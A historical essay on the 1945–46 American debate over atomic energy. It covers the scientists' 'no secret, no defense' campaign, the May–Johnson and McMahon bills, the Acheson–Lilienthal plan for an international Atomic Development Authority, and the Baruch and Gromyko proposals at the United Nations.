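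*December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) gives the movement's slogan as "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!" and calls it somewhat ambiguous. The slogan presents two premises and a conclusion, much like the Agreed Declaration, but leaves out several steps.

"No secret" meant that other countries could work out how to build the bomb for themselves. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago told Time that this should take two to five years. One step missing from the argument was how a country that knew how to build a bomb would get the ore and industry to do it.

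The scientists could support their "no defense" claim with evidence from weapons experts. The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* reports a statement by 515 scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with supporting papers on defence. In one of these, I. A. Getting judged the chance of an adequate defence against atomic missiles to be practically zero. In another, the missile expert Louis Ridenour worried most about bombs that an enemy had hidden in peacetime. He wrote that a bomb would fit inside a grand piano or a sofa, and that the surveillance needed to find it would make ordinary life "all but intolerable". The Canadian general Andrew McNaughton disagreed, saying that defences were already clearly in sight. Even if he was wrong, a country that could not stop an attack might still deter one by threatening to retaliate.

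The 515 scientists demanded "world control" but did not try to outline a plan. Supporters of the slogan could mean anything from a treaty with inspectors to a world government.

The scientists also used the "no secret" argument to oppose secrecy at home. To argue for international control, they had to show only that secrecy would eventually fail. To show that secrecy at home was pointless, they had to show that it would gain nothing worth having in the meantime, since a senator who accepted that the secret would last only five years could still want to guard it until then.

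Most Americans seem to have wanted to guard the secret of the bomb. OSTI reports that in polls from late September 1945, some 70 per cent of the public and more than 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets with other nations. These figures don't measure how long people expected the American monopoly to last, and someone who opposed handing over secrets might also have supported a treaty with inspections. But such widespread opposition explains why any politician who favoured international control had to deny that he was giving the bomb away.

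### The May–Johnson bill

The War Department had hastily drafted the bill that brought the scientists to Washington, known as the May-Johnson bill after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. It proposed a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy, and allowed military officers to hold both posts. The commission would have broad power over nuclear research and could declare any information secret. Breaking its security rules could mean ten years in prison. Drueding gives a maximum of thirty years for passing on information with intent to harm the United States.

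The scientists worried about their freedom to do research and about how the bill would look abroad. Howard Curtis of Oak Ridge said a foreign scientist would conclude from the bill that the Americans were preparing to bomb other countries. The bill also made no provision for a future international agreement.

May's committee heard Patterson, Groves, Bush and Conant on 9 October and closed the hearings the same day. Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill in a telegram meant for publication. Compton, the fourth member of the wartime Scientific Panel, did not sign. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist visiting Chicago, wrote that his confidence in all four was shaken and that he believed "these worthy men were duped".

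The two sides agreed about the monopoly. Bush and Conant had warned Stimson about the limits of secrecy a year before the Federation existed. The two sides differed over how far to trust the government with wide powers. Senior scientists had worked closely with generals and officials for years, and Oppenheimer told Congress that under the bill "a wise commission could operate with almost complete freedom". He also wanted a law quickly, so that physicists could get back to work and international negotiations would have a basis. Many younger scientists had known the army mainly through its security rules. Opposition was strongest at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where those rules had kept colleagues from discussing their work. At Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had insisted on open discussion inside the laboratory, more people accepted his assurances.

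After protests from the scientists, the committee held another day of hearings, at which Szilard and Anderson testified. Scientists from the four main sites took turns visiting Washington to brief senators, and letters against the bill reached Congress from across the country. Truman had withdrawn his support for the bill by the end of November. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative that would create a full-time civilian commission and give it the sole right to produce fissile material. McMahon's bill also provided for sharing scientific information, set penalties no harsher than those of the existing Espionage Act, and stated that later international agreements would override it. In a letter to McMahon early in 1946, Truman recommended that the commission consist exclusively of civilians (Truman Library, 1946).

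### The spy scandal and the final Act

On 16 February 1946 newspapers reported that Canada had broken up a Soviet spy ring. The evidence came from Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk who had left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa with secret papers the previous September. According to Drueding, the police had arrested 22 people on charges of passing information to the Soviet Union, some of it about the bomb.

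The news of the spying did not refute the scientists' argument, since a country can steal information it would otherwise have found for itself. If anything, it supported their assumption that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb. But they had campaigned on "no secret", so people could naturally ask what the spies had been after. Time's phrase, "no lasting secret", would have been easier to defend, because it allowed that theft might speed up a rival's work.

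Opponents of the McMahon bill used the scandal effectively, and letters to Congress supporting the bill almost stopped. Groves declared that Senate hearings and "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" had leaked more about the bomb in four weeks than had leaked during the whole war. He was badly wrong, given what Fuchs and Hall had sent from Los Alamos. Zaidi and Dafoe's general conclusion, that public opinion in this period was influential but poorly informed and easy to manipulate, fits these weeks well.

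On 12 March Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with the right to look into everything the commission did. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington and won the support of General Eisenhower, the army's chief of staff, for limiting military power. Hogness and Vandenberg agreed on a weaker version, which confined the board to military uses of atomic energy.

The scientists did less well on secrecy. In April the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". The original text had treated atomic information as open unless the commission restricted it, and the new text reversed that presumption. The restriction covered even results that an American physicist reached without any secret papers, which is why lawyers later called such information "born secret". The law could not stop Soviet physicists from making the same discoveries.

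Federation leaders set aside their objections and pressed for the bill as a compromise. The Senate passed it on 1 June. The House passed its own version, with 71 amendments, on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. Negotiators from the two chambers removed a House provision that put military men on the commission but kept the death penalty for deliberately leaking secrets. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The law put civilians in control of atomic energy and left room for an international agreement, but its secrecy rules were in some respects harsher than those that had first alarmed the scientists.

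The Act's rules applied to allies too. Few members of Congress knew of the Hyde Park promise of postwar collaboration, which was still secret. The Act cut off most of the exchange with Britain, and the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a substantial rift as a result. Even if the Act kept British scientists out of American plants, Britain could still build its own.

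### Whether the domestic fight was a distraction

The historian Barton Bernstein has charged that the struggle over domestic law distracted the scientists from studying the plans for international control. The timing gives his charge some support. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report appeared in March 1946, while the scientists were fighting Vandenberg's amendment, and the United States presented its plan to the United Nations in June, while they were trying to save the McMahon bill in the House. Drueding, who is sympathetic to the movement, writes that its members were preoccupied with domestic questions when the State Department began its study, and were grateful that the government had undertaken the work.

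By November 1945 some of the scientists were in Washington working out whether inspectors could detect each stage of weapons production. In January 1946 the War Department gave these studies to a committee led by Manson Benedict, an Oak Ridge specialist in isotope separation, which included several members of the scientists' movement. The Chicago group advised Quincy Wright, a professor of international law, whose committee drafted a convention in April. The convention proposed a United Nations authority that could run mines and plants, and a moratorium on large-scale production of fissile material.

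The scientists also had a good reason to deal with the domestic bill first. If Curtis was right about how May–Johnson would look abroad, passing it would have damaged the international negotiations before they began. Bernstein's charge is therefore more convincing for the spring and summer of 1946, when May–Johnson no longer had a chance of passing and the international plans were available. Closer study of those plans might have led the scientists to press for changes in the American proposal, but it would not have given them a comparable way to influence the Soviet government, whose consent any plan required.

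## How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan was meant to work

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan began with a committee that Byrnes appointed on 7 January 1946. Dean Acheson chaired it, and the other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, who had been an assistant secretary under Stimson. Byrnes asked only for a study of the safeguards the United States would need. At their first meeting, the members concluded that they could not judge safeguards without a plan, and that the UN Atomic Energy Commission would expect the American delegate to bring one. On 23 January they appointed a Board of Consultants to draft one.

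David Lilienthal led the board. He was chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that built dams and sold electricity. Oppenheimer was the only physicist. The other three were Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company; Charles Thomas, a vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto; and Harry Winne, who was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. Most of the members had run large technical organisations, which may help explain why they proposed creating one.

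Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and spent more than seven weeks working on little besides international control. Their views differed widely at first, and they expected only to list alternatives with their strengths and weaknesses, but they came to agree on a single plan. They presented it on 16 March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) as "a place to begin". They left many gaps on purpose, because they thought other governments should help to fill them. The State Department published the report, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, on 28 March as a basis for public discussion, not as American policy.

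### Why inspection alone would fail

After Hiroshima, most people who thought seriously about control imagined a treaty in which nations promised not to make atomic bombs and inspectors checked that they complied. The board began with the same idea and unanimously rejected it. Its members still thought inspection vital to any system, but they argued that it could not succeed while every nation remained free to mine uranium, separate isotopes and run reactors for peaceful purposes.

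Peaceful and military atomic work share most of their steps. Both need uranium ore, and a reactor built for power can also make plutonium. Under a simple ban on atomic weapons, a nation could lawfully do much of the work of building a bomb, and inspectors would have to find out how it intended to use the product.

Manson Benedict's committee helped the board with technical questions. The board concluded that inspectors would have to watch every stage on every route from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would also need to know as much about each plant as the people running it. An agency that only inspected would soon fall behind, because its staff could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and a government planning to cheat would hide the discoveries that made cheating easier.

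Barnard and colleagues thought the human problems even more serious. They cited an estimate, without explaining its basis, that a single diffusion plant, which pumps uranium gas through barriers, would need 300 inspectors if a national government ran it. The inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question people of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. They thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. Sooner or later officials would bribe or threaten an inspector, or be accused of it, and each incident would become a quarrel between governments. The board also doubted that able scientists would want such a dreary job. It expected a job that was only policing to attract the sort of men who had enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol.

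The board thought that rivalry between nations underlay all these difficulties. Even if two governments signed a ban and intended to keep it, each could lawfully build reactors and stockpile uranium, and each would know that the other could turn them to military use. Either might start a secret programme only because it feared that the other already had one. More inspectors might ease that fear but would not remove its cause, because a government with large lawful stocks could expel them and convert the stocks quickly. The Franck committee had noticed this danger in 1945 but had not found a way to avoid it.

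Wu relates that two members of Acheson's committee, Conant and Groves, worried that the board was playing down the need for inspection, and that Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Lilienthal readily made changes, but the report remained negative about inspection. McCloy wondered whether the plan might be a way to open up Soviet society. Acheson discouraged this idea because he did not think talks on atomic energy could resolve the basic political differences between the United States and the Soviet Union.

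### Six conditions for a workable plan

Having decided what would not work, the board listed what any adequate plan must do:

1. It must reduce the job of enforcement to a manageable size.
2. It must give clear and reliable danger signals, early enough for other nations to act.
3. It must provide security if nations carry it out, but leave a country such as the United States relatively secure if it collapses.
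4. It must do more than forbid and police, and should encourage research and the peaceful uses of atomic energy.
5. It must be flexible enough to deal with new dangers as the technology develops.
6. It must involve international action and keep rivalry in dangerous work to a minimum.

By the board's reasoning, a ban that relied only on inspectors would fail nearly all of these conditions. The condition about collapse shows most plainly that the board was advising one government. The board wanted a plan that the United States could risk trying even if it did not trust the other parties.

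### When the mine itself is the violation

The board proposed to transfer all dangerous activities from nations to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It defined dangerous activities as steps that were or could become part of making a bomb. The authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries, separation plants and plutonium reactors. According to the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, the idea of controlling uranium at the mine was Oppenheimer's.

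The board illustrated the difference this would make with the example of a government opening a mine in remote mountains. Under a ban with inspectors, the mine would be legal, so the inspectors would have to measure the ore and follow it to the refinery and then to the reactor. If some went missing, the government could blame poor records or say it was building a reserve for future power stations. By the time anyone could show that the ore was for bombs, work on them might be well advanced.

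If only the Authority may mine uranium, a government's own uranium mine is illegal from the day it opens, and nobody needs to trace the ore or find out what the government wants it for. The board called such a mine a "red light". *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* applies the same reasoning to plutonium reactors. It would be a violation for anyone but the Authority to build one, even if the builder truly wanted only electricity. Interfering with one of the Authority's own plants would be an equally clear warning.

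This removes the need to prove intent, but someone still has to find the mine. The board expected the Authority to be much better at detection than a force of inspectors. Its geologists would survey the world continuously and know more than any single nation about where uranium might be. Its engineers would work in many countries and hear about new developments there. As a producer of power, it could also learn where large amounts of electricity were going, which mattered because separation plants used so much of it.

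The board suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If the court found the evidence adequate, it could ask the government to let investigators in. A government with something to hide might refuse, but its refusal would itself be a warning. The board admitted that the idea raised "a host of questions" and left them for further study.

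The Acheson–Lilienthal report is not quite consistent about concealment. The board accepted, in discussing the state of the science, that a nation might manage to hide even a vast effort to build bombs, but it predicted, in describing the Authority's work, that a secret programme on a threatening scale, from the mine to the bomb, "should be impossible to hide". The calcium shipments that the CIA traced to a Soviet uranium plant offer some support for the second view. Under the board's plan, the CIA's analysts would not have needed to estimate the size of the Soviet programme, because any sign that someone other than the Authority was refining uranium would have justified a demand for access.

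### Uranium as the point of control

The plan depended on every bomb-maker needing the same material, and the board concluded that uranium was the only candidate. Large amounts of nuclear energy come from just two sources, the lightest atoms and the heaviest. Light nuclei release energy when they join together, as they do in the sun, but the board saw no prospect of maintaining such reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. Among the heavy elements, uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction.

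Thorium is slightly more abundant than uranium but cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. However, a country that already has a fair amount of uranium can use it to turn thorium into bomb material. The board therefore wanted the Authority to control thorium too, in case some uranium escaped its control.

The board's physics has largely proved correct. The United States set off a large fusion explosion in 1952, sooner than the board's language suggested, but it needed a fission bomb to ignite the fusion fuel, so a country without uranium or thorium still could not make nuclear weapons.

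The plan's geological assumptions have proved less reliable. The board knew that uranium was widespread and expected prospectors to find new sources, but it relied on the experts' view that rich ore forms only under very special conditions. If so, the Authority would need to survey and control only limited areas. Searls, a mining engineer who soon joined the American delegation to the UN commission, already doubted that anyone could manage all the sources this way. Wu notes that uranium later turned up where nobody had expected it in 1946. The Soviet project also managed with poor ore, so looking for rich deposits would not have been enough.

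The board wanted arrangements that would hold for "the next decade or two" and could be extended to other materials if scientists ever found a use for them in bombs. It did not claim to have found a permanent solution. Controlling uranium might have worked for at least the first of those decades, though it would have required more surveying than the board imagined.

Control of ore also fitted the scientists' main argument, because the plan did not depend on secrecy. It would have restrained even a rival that rediscovered everything the Americans knew.

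### Dangerous and safe activities

The board could have given the Authority a monopoly on all atomic energy work, but it thought this would disrupt American industry and cause so much irritation that people might turn against the whole system. An agency with no competent outsiders to deal with might also become inbred and over-centralised. So the board tried to leave nations and private firms whatever work they could safely do.

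The plan counted an activity as dangerous if it solved, or could be subtly altered to solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing the fissile material, and turning that material into a weapon. Work with amounts of material far too small for a bomb could be safe. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* applies this test to seven activities.

| Activity | Class | Who would do it | The board's reason |
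|---|---|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Safe | Nations and private bodies | It offers no route to a bomb |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Safe | Nations and private bodies, under licence | The fuel is unsuitable for bombs, and they make too little new material |
| Power reactors with denatured fuel | Safe, but a marginal case | Nations and private bodies, under licence and supervision | Turning the fuel from one into a few bombs might take two or three years |
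| Finding, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | The Authority | It supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium-235 | Dangerous | The Authority | It makes fissile material |
| Running plutonium reactors and extracting the plutonium | Dangerous | The Authority | It makes fissile material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The Authority | It turns fissile material into a weapon |

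The Authority was meant to prevent atomic war, but it would also study atomic explosives. The board thought a ban on such research would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dangerously uncertain about what was possible. The Authority had to be the first to know if some new method made a safe activity dangerous. For the same reason, the board wanted it to lead in reactor design and isotope separation. The board also hoped that a growing new field would attract able young people, as air transport had done, and that they would make better inspectors than any police force could recruit.

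A nation that wanted a license for a power reactor, for example, would submit its design to the Authority, whose engineers would make sure that nobody could slip in uranium or thorium to make new fissile material. They might require iron or lead parts that the operators could not remove. The Authority would own the fuel and lease it to the nation on terms that gave its staff the right to enter the plant. They would visit often, mainly to give useful engineering advice, so the operators might mind the inspections less.

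The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, because only the Authority's plants could make fuel for the licensed reactors. The board estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so if atomic power became important, roughly half of it would belong to an international monopoly. The Authority would also be unable to license the first power reactors for several years, until there was enough fuel. The board welcomed the delay as a chance to study how to supervise them.

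### Denaturing and the correction of 9 April

The licensed reactors were safe only if their fuel was of little use for bombs, so the board relied on denaturing. Denaturing means mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element, so that it no longer suits a bomb but still works in a reactor. Chemical methods cannot separate the two isotopes, so a country that wanted to recover the pure material would need a smaller version of the separation plants at Oak Ridge.

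The board had warned that a country could remove the denaturant with a large effort and that future discoveries might make denatured material more useful for weapons. But it could not publish the technical details, and many readers took denaturing for a much stronger safeguard than it was. Groves called together leading Manhattan Project scientists, and on 9 April, twelve days after publishing the plan, the State Department released a statement signed by twelve of them, including Oppenheimer and Thomas. The Atomic Archive reproduces the statement with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

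The scientists estimated that a country would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough denatured material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had the plants would need only some months. The scientists thought it unwise to count on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They also disclosed that denaturing would not always prevent an explosion, and that with some materials it would only make the weapon much less effective.

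They stood by the plan and expected denaturing to help it work. This was a reasonable defence, because the board had never proposed to rely on denaturing alone, and the Authority's ownership of the mines and plants did not depend on it. But they did not discuss a weakness that their statement exposed. The Authority would have run separation plants in several countries. A government that seized one might have been able to purify the fuel from its licensed reactors there, which could have cut the time needed to misuse that fuel from the two or three years the board had allowed to months.

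In 1972 Wu described denaturing as a technological forecast that nobody had demonstrated in practice after 25 years. This seems too harsh for uranium, since uranium-235 mixed with enough uranium-238 cannot make a bomb, and most power reactors now run on such a mixture. Plutonium has been much harder to denature. If the board had known this, it would presumably have classed plutonium-fuelled reactors as dangerous, and the Authority would have controlled more of the world's power supply than the board wanted.

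### Spreading the plants, and what would follow a seizure

The board recognised that, with the plants concentrated in the United States, other nations could protect themselves only by relying on the United States to remain peaceful or by starting secret programmes of their own. It therefore proposed that the Authority build similar plants and keep similar stocks in other countries until no nation had an advantage.

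The Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it. The board thought a United Nations guard might be desirable but could be "little more than a token". The real protection would come from spreading plants among rival countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, its rivals would have equivalent plants on theirs. The Authority would therefore have to choose host countries on strategic grounds, even where other places needed the electricity more. A host could still decide where in the country to put the plant, and it might take over the power at the plant's terminals and distribute it as it liked.

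The board estimated that after a seizure, a government would need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to influence the outcome of a war significantly (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). A first bomb might be ready sooner. The estimate also assumed that the Authority kept its stocks as small as it economically could, and either denatured them or held them at concentrations too low for bombs. Otherwise, a seizure might have given a government a good deal of bomb material on the first day.

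During that year, other nations would see what had happened and could act "alone or in concert". The board proposed no penalties and no obligation to go to war, and it did not discuss whether a permanent member of the Security Council could veto action against itself. Penalties and the veto became central to Baruch's changes a few months later. In the board's version, the main deterrent to seizing a plant was a government's knowledge that its rivals could seize their own plants and start building bombs at about the same time.

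A serious objection to this arrangement is that it would have shortened the time between deciding to build bombs and having them. In 1946 a country without plants needed about five years to build a bomb, even on the scientists' short forecasts. If the Authority built plants there, that country might need little more than a year. In exchange, the decision would be obvious to everyone. Whether this was a good bargain depends on what the country would have done otherwise. A country working secretly towards a bomb would become less dangerous to its neighbours, but one that would never have built its own plants would gain an option it had lacked.

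Smaller countries had a further reason to worry. The board promised that no major power need feel insecure, but if another country seized a plant, a country with none on its territory could not seize one in response and would have to depend on a major power to act.

The board acknowledged that its plan, like any other, involved risk. It asked readers to decide whether the risk was great enough to justify making no attempt at control and accepting national atomic armament. This comparison is fair if those were the only two choices, as the board largely assumed. Its members reported that they had looked for alternatives and found none tolerable.

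### Who would run the Authority

The Authority would have run mines, chemical works and power stations in rival countries, and for a long time it might have known more about atomic weapons than any government. The board wanted it to recruit staff from all over the world and give much weight to geographical balance. The board was optimistic that the Authority could attract good people, mainly because the work would be interesting.

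The board had warned that an inspector's work would damage morale and loyalty, but it said much less about the loyalties of the Authority's own staff. People from rival countries would have designed and run the plants together, and some of them would eventually have gone home, taking their know-how with them. The Authority would therefore have spread the skills that the Americans were best able to keep to themselves. The board accepted this. It expected knowledge to become widely shared under the plan and wanted to base security on the balance of plants and materials instead.

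The board suggested that some part of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, supervise the Authority much as congressional committees supervise American government agencies. Nations would also learn about the Authority's work from their citizens on its staff and from dealing with it over licences. The comparison with Congress is not very reassuring, because Congress can pass a budget by majority vote, while a single veto could stop the Security Council from acting. The board might have replied that such details belonged in a charter. It did say that outside experts should have some part even in the dangerous work, which would have given governments a way to check what the Authority told them.

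A charter would have had to settle many other questions. The board wanted it to list the activities that were clearly dangerous or clearly safe, but someone would have to decide the cases in between and revise the list when the technology changed. Some of these decisions might need the consent of every nation, while the Authority could make others alone. The board also left open how to compensate the owners of mines, which mines to work when there was more ore than anyone needed, and what to charge for power. The board thought that practical answers to most of these questions could be found, but that it was too early for one country to dictate them.

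### The order of disclosure and transfer

All this would take years to set up, and in the meantime the United States would have to give up things that it alone possessed. Acheson (1946), in *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the covering letter that his committee sent to Byrnes with the plan, distinguished at least four points at which the United States would have to disclose information:

1. During the negotiations, it would disclose what other governments needed to judge whether the proposals could work.
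2. When the Authority came into being, it would hand over most of the remaining scientific knowledge, but not know-how or the construction of the bomb.
3. When the Authority was ready to run industrial plants, it would provide the know-how for them.
4. At the last stage, when the Authority took over research on explosives, it would explain how to build a bomb.

Acheson's committee estimated how much the first disclosures might help another country build a bomb. If the country already had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build one within five years, the information might save it as much as a year. If its programme was going to take considerably longer, the information would make no appreciable difference. The committee seriously doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could manage a five-year programme, but the Soviet Union proved it wrong. The doubt sounds like that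 of Groves, who was one of the five who signed the committee's letter. Bush and Conant also signed it, although they had predicted a Soviet bomb within about four years.

The board had a good answer to the objection that even the first step gave too much away. It compared what the negotiators would have to know with the three classes of secrets that Richard Tolman's committee had drawn up. Much of this information was already public or in the class for prompt release. The rest was perhaps a third of the class that Tolman's committee wanted to release eventually, for the sake of American security. The United States would therefore be sharing information somewhat earlier that its own experts thought it should share anyway.

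The physical transfers would begin with raw materials, followed by plants and then explosives. The board believed the rest of the plan would not work without control of uranium, and the charter might require the Authority to certify that it controlled the ore before it took on certain other functions. The United States would keep its bombs, fissile material and plants until it handed them over, and the plants would remain on American soil even after that. If the plan collapsed during these years, the United States would be better placed than any other country to make atomic weapons, which met the board's condition that a collapse should leave it relatively secure.

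The plan required the United States to stop making bombs at some stage, but not when it proposed the plan or when the Authority began operating. Acheson's committee left the timing to the government as a matter of the highest policy. Stimson had been willing to offer to stop at the beginning.

The board treated the timing of most of these steps separately from the design of the system. It thought the order of the steps might decide whether other nations accepted the plan, but not whether the plan could work once they had. The two questions were connected, however, because a system that needed the Soviet Union's uranium could not work without Soviet consent. Under the order the board preferred, Soviet leaders might have had to let foreign geologists search their country while American factories were still making bombs.

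## The Baruch Plan and the failure of the negotiations

On 17 March 1946, the day Acheson's committee sent its plan to Byrnes, Truman asked Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had served presidents since the First World War. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman chose him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and gave him the power to make policy. This bypassed the State Department and the board that had just spent two months learning the subject. Baruch chose as his advisers friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy. Truman soon regretted the appointment and later recalled that Baruch had wanted "public recognition".

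Baruch hoped to draft his own proposal. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he feared that an already public report would constrain him. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for it, but after months of argument he accepted most of it. Zaidi and Dafoe think he may have changed it partly to appear as its author, but also to reduce the risk to the United States if the plan failed and to protect private industry. They also mention the historian Shane Maddock's harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. The plan's terms alone don't show whether Maddock is right, because a sincere negotiator who distrusted the Soviet Union might have proposed the same ones.

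### The speech of 14 June

Baruch told the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". In his speech of 14 June 1946, he kept the Atomic Development Authority, its sole right to study atomic explosives, and the spreading of plants and stocks around the world. His main addition was punishment. The board had said nothing about penalties, and the Department of Energy attributes this to a wish not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for five offences:

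- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence.

Baruch suggested that individuals might stand trial on the principles the Allies were applying to Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. He did not say what would happen to a guilty state, and left governments to set the penalties in the treaty.

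Baruch proposed to end the Security Council veto for atomic violations alone, so that no permanent member could block its own punishment. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. But a year would leave considerable time for debate. The stronger argument was that a guilty government with a veto could block action indefinitely.

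Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch shifted responsibility for mining from the Authority to private industry, but his speech is less definite. He wanted the Authority to bring uranium and thorium "under its dominion" with as little interference as possible with existing companies and state enterprises, and he said the exact form of control would depend on the geology and economics of each deposit. Private firms or governments could therefore have gone on running mines, which would have weakened the board's "red light".

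Baruch also wanted the Authority, as one of its first tasks, to find out exactly how much uranium and thorium the world had and where it was. He said nobody could draw up fair production plans before that. The board had also wanted to begin with raw materials, but Baruch made the survey an explicit early step. It would have covered every country, and the Soviet Union had more to lose from it than the United States because secrecy about its resources was one of its few advantages.

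Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how only after governments had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. Baruch repeated that the system had to be adequate but did not say who would decide whether it was.

American newspapers mostly approved, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reports that delegates privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

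### Gromyko's proposal of 19 June

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of his speech, he said that the secret of atomic energy could not remain indefinitely with one country or group of countries, and that many countries would inevitably acquire it. He concluded that countries should exchange information and ban the weapon. The Agreed Declaration had made much the same forecast but called for safeguards before disclosure.

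Gromyko read out a draft convention whose parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop making and keeping them, and to destroy all existing ones within three months of its taking effect. They would regard a violation as a crime against humanity, and within six months each government would pass its own laws to punish offenders. According to a cable that the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) sent home that evening, Gromyko also proposed two committees. One would arrange exchanges of scientific information, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials. The other would draft agreements and study how to police production and impose sanctions. The Department of Energy notes that he wanted governments to consider enforcement measures only after the convention was in place.

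That day Gromyko stressed that the great powers must be unanimous, but he did not discuss the veto directly. He soon rejected any attempt to limit it and said that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

Leaving punishment to national law was a weak point. It might deal with a rogue engineer, but a government secretly building a bomb would hardly prosecute itself. In *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from July, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that earlier bans on weapons had failed. Thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and bacteria in 1925, he said, but all the major states had continued to study these weapons. The major powers had largely refrained from using gas in the Second World War, as Gromyko could have pointed out, but the protocol banned only the use of gas, so each side still had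 the means to retaliate. The Soviet convention would have taken those means away from every country that obeyed it.

### What each side would give up, and when

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed most seriously about the order of the steps toward international control. Baruch left the exact stages to a future charter, so the table below uses the Acheson–Lilienthal plan to fill the gaps in his speech.

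| Stage | The United States has given up | The United States still holds | The Soviet Union has given up | The Soviet Union still holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch:** negotiations | Enough information to explain its proposals | Bombs, plants, know-how and the right to make more bombs | Nothing | Secrecy about its ore and its atomic project |
| **Baruch:** treaty in force, Authority created | More information, and its veto over punishment | Bombs, plants, most know-how and bomb production | The right to build a bomb, and its veto over punishment | Its secrecy, until the survey starts |
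| **Baruch:** survey and control of ore | Control of its own ore | Bombs, plants, most know-how and bomb production | Control of its ore, and secrecy about where it is | Its army, and what its scientists know |
| **Baruch:** transfer of plants | Control of its plants, and the know-how to run them | Its bombs | Control of any plants it has built | Its army, and what its scientists know |
| **Baruch:** control fully effective | Its bombs, and the knowledge of how to make them | Experienced staff, and the Authority's plants on its soil | Nothing more | Its army, and the Authority's plants on its soil |
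| **Gromyko:** convention in force | The right to make, keep or use bombs | Its bombs for up to three months, plants and know-how | The right to make, keep or use bombs | Secrecy, its atomic project and its veto |
| **Gromyko:** three months later | All its bombs | Plants and know-how | Nothing that anyone could check | Secrecy, its atomic project and its veto |
| **Gromyko:** controls, if governments agree on them | Whatever the controls require | Its veto | Whatever the controls require | Its veto |

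Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, attacked the order of steps in Baruch's plan in a letter to Truman in July, and in public in September. Wallace thought the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of how far its scientists had got and of how much uranium and thorium it had. He wrote that the United States was "asking her to reveal her only two cards immediately" in return for a promise, and would then decide whether to go on with the game.

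The third row of the table supports his point. If the United States withdrew at that stage, it would have learned where the Soviet ore was while keeping its bombs and factories. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Inspectors would also have identified potential military targets. Wallace warned Truman that the Soviet Union might fear an attack on the sites it revealed, and some American generals did favour preventive war. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process.

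Wallace's objection applies almost as well to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, which also put raw materials first and bombs last. He also overestimated America's bargaining strength, through no fault of his own. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that the United States had about seven bombs in January 1946, when one military planning committee was assuming 196. Even Truman did not know the number, and he was shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947.

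American officials had an equally good reason to fear Gromyko's sequence. They were rapidly demobilising their army while Soviet troops remained in the middle of Europe, and they saw the bomb as a deterrent. Under his convention, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months. The Soviet Union could have promised not to build any and kept working on them, and nobody would have had the right to inspect. The United States would still have had its plants and could have made more bombs after discovering the deception, but it might have discovered it too late. The worry was realistic, as Kurchatov started his first reactor in the month of the Commission's vote.

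### Whether the veto mattered

Baruch spent much of the summer and autumn on the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this a mistake. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty seriously enough to threaten the others, cooperation at the United Nations would already have collapsed, and a vote there would make little difference. Wallace added that the other parties would still be free to respond as they chose, so a Soviet veto could not stop the United States from going to war.

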